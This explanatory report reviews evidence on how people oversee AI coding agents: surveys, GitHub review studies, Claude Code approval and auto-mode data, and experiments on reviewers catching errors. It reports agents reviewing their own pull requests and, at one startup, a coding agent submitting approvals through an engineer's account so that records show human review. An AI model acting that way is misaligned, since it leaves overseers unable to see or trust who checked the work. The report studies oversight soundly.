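According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (January 2026), 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-written code to be functionally correct. That figure counts everyone except the 4% who completely agreed, on a five-point scale, that they trusted the code, so it includes people who somewhat agreed and people who were neutral. Few careful engineers would completely agree that human code is correct either. When Sonar asked whether AI code was of poorer quality than code written by developers, only 27%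 to 37% agreed, depending on the size of their company.

Sonar also asked whether respondents agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Committing code means recording a set of changes in the project's history, usually before opening a pull request. Of the respondents, 48% completely agreed, another 27% appear to have somewhat agreed, and about 14% disagreed. Someone who somewhat agrees that they "always" check presumably checks most of the time, so the survey suggests that about three quarters of respondents usually or always check their AI-written code.

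News coverage made this sound worse. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reported in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-written code, and that 38% blame the time it takes. Sonar's 38% are the people who said, in answer to a separate question, that reviewing AI code requires more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar did not ask them whether they skipped the check, or why. Another 27% found AI code easier to review, which would leave about a third who saw little difference.

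These answers varied with experience. Among developers with up to ten years of experience, 40% found AI code harder to review than human code, compared with 29% of those with 20 years or more. The less experienced group was also more likely to agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable (66% against 48%). The more experienced developers may spot flaws more easily, use AI for tasks it handles well, or miss more of the flaws. A survey of opinions can't distinguish between these explanations.

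Sonar has an obvious interest in the subject, and its report ends with a chapter about its product, SonarQube. That chapter says developers who don't use SonarQube are 80% more likely to report that AI has led to more frequent outages, but the underlying shares are 7% compared with 4%. Companies that buy a checking tool probably differ from others in many ways, so even this small gap is weak evidence about SonarQube's effect. Sonar's interest doesn't invalidate the answers on checking, which are specific and come with their exact wording, but it helps explain why Sonar counted only the people who completely agreed in its headline figure.

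More organisations seem to have tightened their checks than loosened them. In the same survey, 36% said AI had led their organisation to review code quality more rigorously, while about 12% appear to have reported less rigorous review. Another 29% were still working out what to change.

### LeadDev: what does manual review involve?

LeadDev, a publisher and conference organizer for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe for a November 2026 report. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the report. Of those surveyed, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*).

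That finding and Sonar's 48% can both be true, though the first sounds far more reassuring. They describe different people doing different amounts of checking at different times.

| | Sonar | LeadDev |
|---|---|---|
| Whose checking | The respondent's own | Developers at the respondent's workplace |
| How much code | Always | Most or all |
| By what point | Before committing | Before merging |
| Answers counted | Complete agreement only | "Most" and "all" together |
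| Result | 48% | 82% |
| Who paid | Sonar, which sells static analysis | CodeRabbit, which sells AI review |

Suppose a team has ten developers. Five read all their AI-written code before committing it, four usually do, and one relies on the tests. Colleagues then read 85% of the team's changes before merging them. If Sonar surveyed this team, 50% would completely agree that they always check. If LeadDev surveyed it, 100% could truthfully answer that developers review most or all of the AI-written code, even though 15% of the team's changes were merged without a second reader.

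The word "always" probably accounts for much of the gap. Including those who somewhat agreed raises Sonar's figure to about 75%, not far below LeadDev's. ITPro mentions a 2025 survey covering a different stage, by Cloudsmith, a company that sells tools for managing software packages, in which 67% said they actively reviewed code before deployment. All these figures are shares of respondents who say they check code, but they are easy to mistake for the share of AI-written code that a person has read.

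LeadDev's respondents may also have had little data on code review. Kerner reports that 24% said their organisations tracked no code review metrics. Only 22% said their organisations tracked escaped defects, while 30% said they tracked how many AI tokens staff used. A manager without review records is giving an impression of what other people do, and the official process may influence that impression.

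The survey is more useful on how thoroughly developers review AI-written code. Of the respondents, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In the discount-code example, a reviewer who understood only the intent would have approved the line that broke the old gift codes.

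Reviewers also had trouble understanding code before AI. Bacchelli and Bird heard the same complaint at Microsoft in 2013, and LeadDev has no pre-AI figure to compare with its 58%. "Very confident" is also a strong answer, like Sonar's "completely agree", and the other 74% presumably include people who were fairly confident. But the confidence question was about AI-written code compared with human-written code, so the result suggests that many reviewers find AI-written code harder to understand fully.

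Many reviewers also lack the knowledge to decide where to look. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the design of the whole system and how much could break if it failed, and 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently, while 42% said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently and 42% said they left the matter to each team.

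Organisations often use both manual and AI review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written, so at least some organisations that review most code by hand must also do this. When an AI reviewer flagged a problem, 74% always or usually had a person verify it, which catches false alarms but not errors the AI reviewer missed.

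CodeRabbit itself is less cautious than most respondents. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payments, permissions or database structure to an engineer who owns that part of the code. CodeRabbit has reason to recommend this arrangement because it sells the tool that makes it possible, but it evidently trusts the arrangement enough to use it on its own product.

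### Do developers let agents work alone?

Developers can supervise an agent by approving its actions while it works, as well as by reading the finished code. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. Most (69%) used a single agent.

The article calls human review "the gold standard", a stronger claim than the poll answers support. In this poll, a developer who approves every command before an agent runs it would count as more cautious than one who leaves an agent alone overnight in a sealed test environment. But the first developer may never open the files the agent has edited, while the second might read every line in the morning and so know more about the code.

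The other 37% let agents run unattended at least sometimes or gave no clear answer. People with several specialised agents were more likely to use them daily than people with one (85% compared with 54%). Several agents used daily produce much more code than one used occasionally, so the share of developers who closely supervise an agent may overstate the share of agent work that anyone closely supervises.

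### More code to review

Several surveys in 2026 found that review had become more work. In LeadDev's survey, half of respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. More respondents reported slower review (38%) than faster review (25%), and 45% said that review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. An earlier LeadDev survey had similar results, and LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) had already called manual review the bottleneck in April.

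Kerner reports that in a survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-written code than a year before. This was to be expected, because the share of developers who used AI for at least half their code had risen from 12% to 42%, so there was much more AI-written code to review. The finding doesn't show that each change took longer to review, or that developers spent more time on review overall, since some of them were probably reviewing less code written by people.

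JetBrains, which sells code editors and testing systems, heard similar complaints from teams that used AI. The teams said the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to assess, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some also had trouble tracking which changes AI had made. The article gives no percentages, so it's unclear how common these complaints were.

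Atlassian surveyed more than 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a German-language article on shrinking time savings, reports that 65% of developers said they had extra work reviewing AI-written code, though 87% of the professionals agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster. It also reports that 72% saw more friction in their work than before AI. That figure probably includes everyone who saw no real change, because InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that 28% noticed less friction, and the two figures add up to 100%.

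InfoQ also reports that engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers said they did. Leaders may get the difficult cases, or may now use agents a lot themselves. One group may also misjudge its own time.

Work records support the surveys on this point. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events from 718 firms, including GitHub activity and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Coding productivity rose more than firms' output, which Chen and Stratton attribute to the bottleneck in review.

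Longer reviews do not necessarily mean more careful reading, because GitHub records when a review begins and ends, and a pull request may spend most of that time waiting. Osmani quotes figures from Faros AI in which the median review took more than five times as long as before, while the wait for a first response roughly doubled. Osmani warns that Faros has a stake in these findings because it sells analytics to engineering teams. The extra comments in Chen and Stratton's data are better evidence that somebody was reading the code, although an AI reviewer can leave comments too.

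### How far to believe self-reports

Developers' accounts of how AI affects their own work have been badly wrong before. The best-known test is a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude models of the time.

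The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

METR began a second experiment with a larger group in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR concluded that the new figures were unreliable and probably understated the speedup, because some developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR thought it likely that AI sped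 developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

The second experiment does not restore confidence in people's estimates of their own time, and Atlassian's survey gives another reason to doubt them. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026 (26% according to InfoQ), even though AI tools improved greatly over that year. Extra review may have offset some of the savings, and the samples may have differed, but such a steep fall suggests that many of the earlier answers were guesses.

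Developers may report more accurately whether they checked AI code than how much time it saved them, because estimating saved time requires imagining how long the same task would have taken without AI. But developers know they are expected to check, and one who has just told a survey that AI code often looks right but isn't may be reluctant to admit merging it unread. This would raise Sonar's 48% figure, while the survey's strict wording lowers it by excluding people who check nearly everything. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

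In a questionnaire from METR's first trial, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, according to METR's analysis of screen recordings. These results are compatible because the tools of early 2025 mostly produced short pieces of code, and the developers threw away more than half of what the AI generated. Reading every line takes far longer when an agent changes thirty files.

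## What do project records show about who reviews AI-written code?

GitHub logs which account opened each pull request, which accounts commented on or approved it, and when someone merged it, so these records don't depend on what developers remember or are willing to admit. Researchers have used them to compare the review of agents' code with the review of people's code. In projects that have both, people visibly take part in reviewing almost the same share of agent-authored pull requests as human-authored ones. But with agent-authored pull requests, that person is more often the one who asked for the change, and more of the comments are instructions to the agent.

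### Finding the agents' work

Researchers first have to work out which pull requests agents wrote. Some agents submit work through their own accounts, which makes it easy to find. Others submit it through the account of the developer using them, which *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes as common.

The simplest method is to count only the pull requests that an AI tool's own account opened, as Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the branch names that particular agents use and for traces of an agent in the first commit, then labelled everything else human. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, started from AIDev, a public dataset of agent-authored pull requests with a human comparison group. They searched the comparison group for signs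 of AI tools, checked the results by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests, a large number compared with the 5,574 human ones they then analysed.

All these methods miss undisclosed AI use, and private records from one company suggest that they could miss a lot. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 786 pull requests merged at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, partly by checking saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. Only 229 had an explicit marker, such as an agent's name in the list of co-authors, so a search for markers would have missed about two thirds. The team had three engineers and used agents unusually heavily, so the proportion will differ elsewhere. But when agents' work is counted as human, the two groups look more alike than they are.

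### Who comments on pull requests

Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by humans in the same repositories. Each repository had at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. About 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of the humans'.

Much of that review came from AI. Among reviewed agent-authored pull requests, 58% had comments only from AI reviewers and 8% had comments only from people. For reviewed human-authored pull requests, the figures were 53% and 25%. The table gives the results as shares of all pull requests, including those without a review.

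| Who commented | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI reviewers and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

The last two rows add up to 30.1% for agent-authored pull requests and 30.8% for human-authored ones, so people in these projects were about as likely to comment on either. The larger difference is that AI reviewers usually joined those discussions too when an agent had written the code.

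The result depends heavily on whether the pull requests being compared come from the same repositories. Duma and colleagues also looked at a wider set of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular repositories, many of which had no human pull requests in the sample. People commented on only 16% of these agent-authored pull requests, compared with the 31% for human-authored code. Much of that gap comes from which projects are in each group, so it is weak evidence that people neglect agents' work.

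Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if a person read and approved it without commenting. The "nobody" row therefore overstates how much code went unread, and some of the pull requests in the "AI reviewers only" row were also read by people who left no comment. A comment doesn't prove careful reading either. The researchers warn against treating their results as definitive evidence that human oversight has fallen.

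### Comments that steer the agent

Duma and colleagues also sorted the human comments by purpose. They counted a comment as steering if it named an AI tool alongside a command such as "fix", "test" or "update". Steering made up 26% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests, but under 2% on human-authored ones. Commands or notices for other automated systems, such as a request to run the tests again, made up another 9% on agent-authored pull requests and 5% on human-authored ones.

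All remaining human comments went into a single category, which made up 66% of the total for agent-authored code and 94% for human-authored code. This category included detailed criticism of the code, but also "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because the researchers couldn't reliably separate the detailed comments from the brief ones. People took part equally often in both kinds of pull request, but even counting the brief comments, they wrote about 43 for every 100 agent-authored pull requests, compared with 74 for every 100 human-authored ones.

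The gap in actual assessment may be smaller, because a steering comment can contain a judgement about the code. If the reviewer of the discount-code fix wrote "@copilot update this so the old gift codes still work", the comment would count as steering, yet it would show that the reviewer had understood the change and found its worst flaw. "@copilot fix the tests" would also count as steering, but a reviewer could write it without reading the code. The method sorted comments accurately by whom they addressed, agreeing with manual labels for 96.5% of a sample of 800, but it couldn't measure how much thought lay behind them.

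Some reviewers use their knowledge of the project when reviewing agents' code. Farrag analysed 92,042 comments on agent-authored pull requests opened in 2,034 repositories between December 2024 and September 2026. All the comments came from people other than the account that had opened the pull request. About 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item that the change had not touched. In one case, an agent had written documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed out that another function already in the project suited the more common use. Such comments were more frequent in larger repositories, for both human-authored and agent-authored code. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software searched for exact names and missed many references.

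### Is the person who asked a second reader?

Duma and colleagues counted whether people took part, but a person who comments on a change they asked an agent to make is in a different position from a colleague who comes to it fresh. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two. They drew 3,000 repositories from a public list of projects that had both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests between May and November 2025, and were able to retrieve 2,860. They collected each project's full history from January 2020 to February 2026, a total of more than 2.5 million pull requests. Agents' pull requests were very rare before 2025, so the comparison effectively begins in May of that year.

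In the discount-code example, suppose the developer hands the customers' complaint to an agent, which opens a pull request. She reads the diff, asks for a clearer variable name, then approves and merges the change without anyone else looking at it. She is a second reader if the agent counts as the author, but if it counts as a tool, she is an author checking her own work.

The first four rows of the table are averages over projects from Agarwal and colleagues, and the last two show what each view implies.

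| Who took part in reviewing merged changes | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who asked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| **A second reader, if the agent is the author** | **65.5%** | **48.0%** |
| **A second reader, if the agent is a tool** | **25.4%** | **48.0%** |

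Each view is right about some mistakes. The developer didn't write the code, so she may notice a slip that she would have overlooked in her own. But she probably won't think of the old gift codes, which she overlooked when she made the request, so the 25.4% is the better measure of independent review. By that measure, agents' code gets about half as much independent review as human code. The 65.5% still shows the share of agents' changes in which any person visibly took part, but the comparable figure for human-authored code is 69.5%, which also counts authors who comment on their own work.

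The low figure partly reflects how Agarwal and colleagues averaged. They weighted every project equally, so a hobby project with four pull requests counted as much as a company's project with four thousand, and many small projects have no second person to review code. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within each project and still found more author-only review of agents' work, so solo developers using more agents don't fully explain the gap.

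The same data look better when analyzed by project and month, leaving out changes that no person had reviewed. About half of these project-months contained no author-only review of agents' code. Many projects that review agents' work seem to involve a second person routinely, while others almost never do.

### Review became more common after mid-2025

Review practices also changed rapidly during the period covered by the averages above. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of the agent-authored pull requests in the sample without human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-authored pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%. The share of projects that merged every agent-authored pull request without review fell from 34% to 13% over roughly the same period.

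Projects that skipped review did so selectively. People merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rate for human-written code varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams were judging which changes carried the most risk. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, if the same agent wrote the code they check.

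Merging also slowed down between May 2025 and early 2026. The median merge time rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agent-authored pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human-authored ones. The gap between agents and humans is hard to interpret, since agents may get simpler tasks, and a developer waiting for her own agent's result can merge it without waiting for a colleague. Half of the agent-authored pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-authored ones.

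Coverage rose mostly because people looked at agents' changes that would earlier have received no human review. The share of reviews that brought in a second person grew much less. Some evidence also suggests that people read less closely as volume rises. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. That rate was far lower still for accounts used by automated fleets of agents.

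Comments per line will fall if the amount of code grows faster than people can comment on it, so we can't tell from that measure whether reviewers became careless or just ran out of time. The results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a project can give every pull request a human review while each review covers more code in less detail.

### Rounds of review, merge rates and size

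When people do discuss an agent's code, the discussion runs slightly longer. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing agents' code than when reviewing human code.

That could mean that agents' code is harder to get right or to understand, or that another round is less trouble with an agent that responds within minutes. The result rests on a small part of the data, since only 6,519 of the conversations were human reviews of agents' code, compared with 116,874 human reviews of code that the researchers classed as human-written. Some of the code in the second group was presumably agents' work that developers had submitted under their own names. All the projects also made substantial use of AI reviewers, which started more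 than half of the conversations. AI reviewers rarely commented on agents' code, and when they did, the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code 94% of the time.

Studies disagree about whether projects merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. Li and colleagues, who built the AIDev dataset, found that they do. According to Farrag's summary, Watanabe and colleagues found the same when they compared pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones from the same authors and projects. But Agarwal and colleagues cite other work in which pull requests from Claude or Codex did better than human ones. Much of this research uses AIDev, but the results depend on which agents and projects each study includes.

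The choice of projects matters because a merge means different things in different projects. When a developer working alone merges a change she asked an agent to make, the merge shows that she was satisfied. In a popular project, the maintainers (the people who run it) may receive an agent's work from a stranger without having asked for it. Farrag cites a study by Bhavnagri in which projects with more stars merged agents' pull requests less often. A sample with many small personal projects will therefore tend to have a high merge rate, whatever the quality of the code.

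Studies also disagree about size, with some finding that agents' pull requests are larger than human ones and others finding them smaller and more focused. They agree more about the effect of size, and several found that larger pull requests were less likely to be merged. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for size, so some of the differences they found between agents' and people's pull requests may come from the kind of change rather than from who wrote it.

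*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 repositories facing growing numbers of AI-generated contributions. The merge rate for people who contributed only once was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. That figure covers all one-time contributors, so some newcomers who wrote their own code may also have found it harder to get it accepted.

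### Approvals inside companies

These studies cover public repositories, where volunteers often review strangers' work and approval is optional unless the project's rules require it. Companies more often require approval before a merge, so review can look nearly universal in their records.

Manji's company, for example, was preparing for an audit of its security controls. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into its main codebase, excluding automated updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to an agent, but nobody recorded which.

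An approval record therefore identifies an account, not necessarily a person. Manji discovered this only by matching GitHub's records with the agents' transcripts, which outside researchers don't have. Data from one startup can't show how common the practice is, but the problem affects any study that counts approvals from human accounts as human review, including studies of public projects.

### Approving what agents do

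A pull request also shows little about how closely anyone supervised the agent before it submitted the work. AI companies have better records of that. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among people who had signed up since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

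Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's request until Claude stops working.) Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise Claude, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but part of the rise would happen even if users watched no more closely. Users who approve each action can refuse one when Claude asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, while 17% came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Claude itself classified the reasons because privacy rules kept staff from reading the sessions. The users at each level of experience are also different people.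 Anyone who reached 750 sessions between September and February averaged about five a day, and people that enthusiastic may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning.

Users who kept the permission prompts on rarely refused one. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93%. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most commands are routine and safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic believes many users were clicking through by reflex, and in an experiment it commissioned, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

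The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. So they evidently did pay attention when Claude asked about the task itself, as reviewers do when they use their comments to tell an agent what to do next.

Anthropic used the approval figures to argue for asking people for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

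## Do human reviewers catch errors in AI-written code?

GitHub can record that a person approved a change, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake in it. Researchers can test this by planting errors in code and counting how many the reviewers find. In ordinary code, reviewers find about half. The evidence on AI-written code is less direct. Studies measure how long reviewers look at it, which changes experienced maintainers reject, and how often releases cause problems.

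### How many errors people catch in human-written code

*First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to a Java program. The researchers had planted two errors without telling the reviewers. One was a "corner case", an error that shows up only in unusual circumstances, and the other was a missing "break", the instruction that stops Java from continuing into the next block of code. Of the reviewers, 52 found the corner case, 50 found the missing break, and 30 found neither. The researchers had excluded anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task, so hasty reviewers probably catch fewer errors than these results show.

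Other experiments gave similar results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, found a median of 50% of the planted problems without AI help. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 43% of defects when they read the code however they liked and 35% when they followed a checklist, a difference that could be due to chance.

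Companies' own records give higher figures. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an IBM product where inspection found 82% of all known defects. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while tests of individual parts of the program found 8. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an avionics organisation where peer review found 68%.

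IBM's figure is somewhat too high, because IBM could count only the defects that somebody eventually found. The avionics reviewers also read slowly, at a little over 200 lines an hour. Experiments give figures that are too low, because participants usually don't know the program and nothing bad happens if they miss an error. Half is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for the share of errors one person will catch in unfamiliar code. A team that knows its product and reads slowly can probably catch more.

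The estimate that reviewers catch half of errors may be too high for the hardest ones, because researchers have to plant mistakes that people can find in one sitting. Monperrus cites a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" in the sense of deep logic errors. Reviewers are better at noticing problems that tests overlook. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such problems made up 75% of the defects that reviewers found.

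### Do people look harder at AI-written code?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether reviewers treat code differently when they think an AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers labelled certain sections in two of the files as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code before October 2021. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a section with its label and others saw it without, so differences in the code can't explain differences in how people read it.

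Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, except in very short sections, where the label made no meaningful difference. The label added about 5 seconds for one six-line section that took about 15 seconds without it, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a more complex section of 25 lines.

The label didn't change how closely people scanned the code. Readers' eyes tend to make shorter jumps when they study a text in detail, and the jumps were about as long with a label as without one. Many participants had said that they reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues concluded that they had only spent more time on it.

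That conclusion is a bit harsh, since someone who reads the same lines twice at the same pace has arguably been more thorough. It's also unclear how much of the extra time came from wariness about AI. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. Reviewers might have done the same with a colleague's written instructions.

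Some participants looked for the mistakes they expected AI to make. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI more looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code and reported paying little attention to it unless there was time to spare, although the eye tracker recorded longer looks at the labelled sections. If reviewers expect the wrong kind of mistake, spending more time on the code may not help them much.

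The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they didn't measure how many faults people found. They cite another study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That makes it plausible that the label helped, but doesn't show it.

In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured whether reviewers made the right decision by asking 37 students to accept or reject six patches (small fixes) for real bugs in JFreeChart, a Java program for drawing charts. The researchers varied whether a patch was labelled high or low priority, and whether its author was presented as a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a less experienced one paid $40.

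Participants judged patches correctly 68% of the time when they saw the senior author's name and 65% when they saw the junior's. They spent about 10% longer on high-priority patches and rated them higher in quality, but the difference in accuracy (70% compared with 63%) could easily be chance. Participants could explore the whole program and had ten minutes for each patch, yet about a third of all their decisions were wrong, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

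Both supposed authors were human, so this result bears only indirectly on AI-written code. It does show that a label can change how long people look at code and what they think of it, without clearly improving their decisions. Neither experiment counted the errors people found in code that an AI had actually written, so neither provides a figure to compare with the 50% for human-written code.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

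METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to answering this question, because AI had written the code and the reviewers knew the projects. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the SWE-bench benchmark chosen so that the tests would be fair to valid solutions, reviewed 296 changes by AI models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

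The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. To make that adjustment, METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

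Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem, and some solved it but broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more changes accepted than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejections were only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality.

People who know a project catch functional errors that tests miss. METR's study can't show what share of the errors they caught, because nobody knew the total. The maintainers also turned down almost a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had accepted. They may have noticed flaws that earlier reviewers missed, but on average they considered these fixes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the objections were probably small or a matter of taste.

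The conditions for reviewing were also unusually favourable. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The problems were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. A developer with a queue of long pull requests has less time and less reason to look closely.

The AI models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human developer normally would, which put them at a disadvantage. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a real project might have required them. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR notes that later models might do better and doesn't interpret the results as a limit on what AI can do.

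### Do more errors reach users?

If reviewers miss more errors, more releases should go wrong. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade, asks about this in its annual survey, which nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered in June and July 2025. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) measures "instability" by combining the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and made because of an incident. Comparing similar people in similar workplaces, DORA estimated that those who had adopted AI more would report more instability, but also faster delivery and better code.

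The link between AI and better code partly reflects how DORA measured AI adoption. It asked how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem and how much they trusted its output. People who trust AI's output tend to think well of code written with it. The finding that they also reported more failed releases is more convincing, because enthusiasm for AI can't explain it. More frequent releases alone can't explain it either, because both measures of instability are shares of all releases.

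The survey still can't show that AI caused the failures. A team under pressure to ship quickly might both use more AI and break more things. Even if AI was the cause, reviewers may not have been the weak point. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) argues that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process, such as poor automated testing and slow feedback.

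DORA had found a similar link in 2024, when it estimated that instability rose by 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI adoption. According to TechTarget, DORA measured these effects differently in 2025, so it's hard to say whether the link has become stronger or weaker. A more recent DORA figure, in which failed changes rise from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, is an assumption in a sample calculator for estimating the return on AI spending, not a finding (InfoQ, 2026).

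CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The first group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, 1.7 times the second group's 6.45. Logic and correctness errors were 75% more common in the first group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

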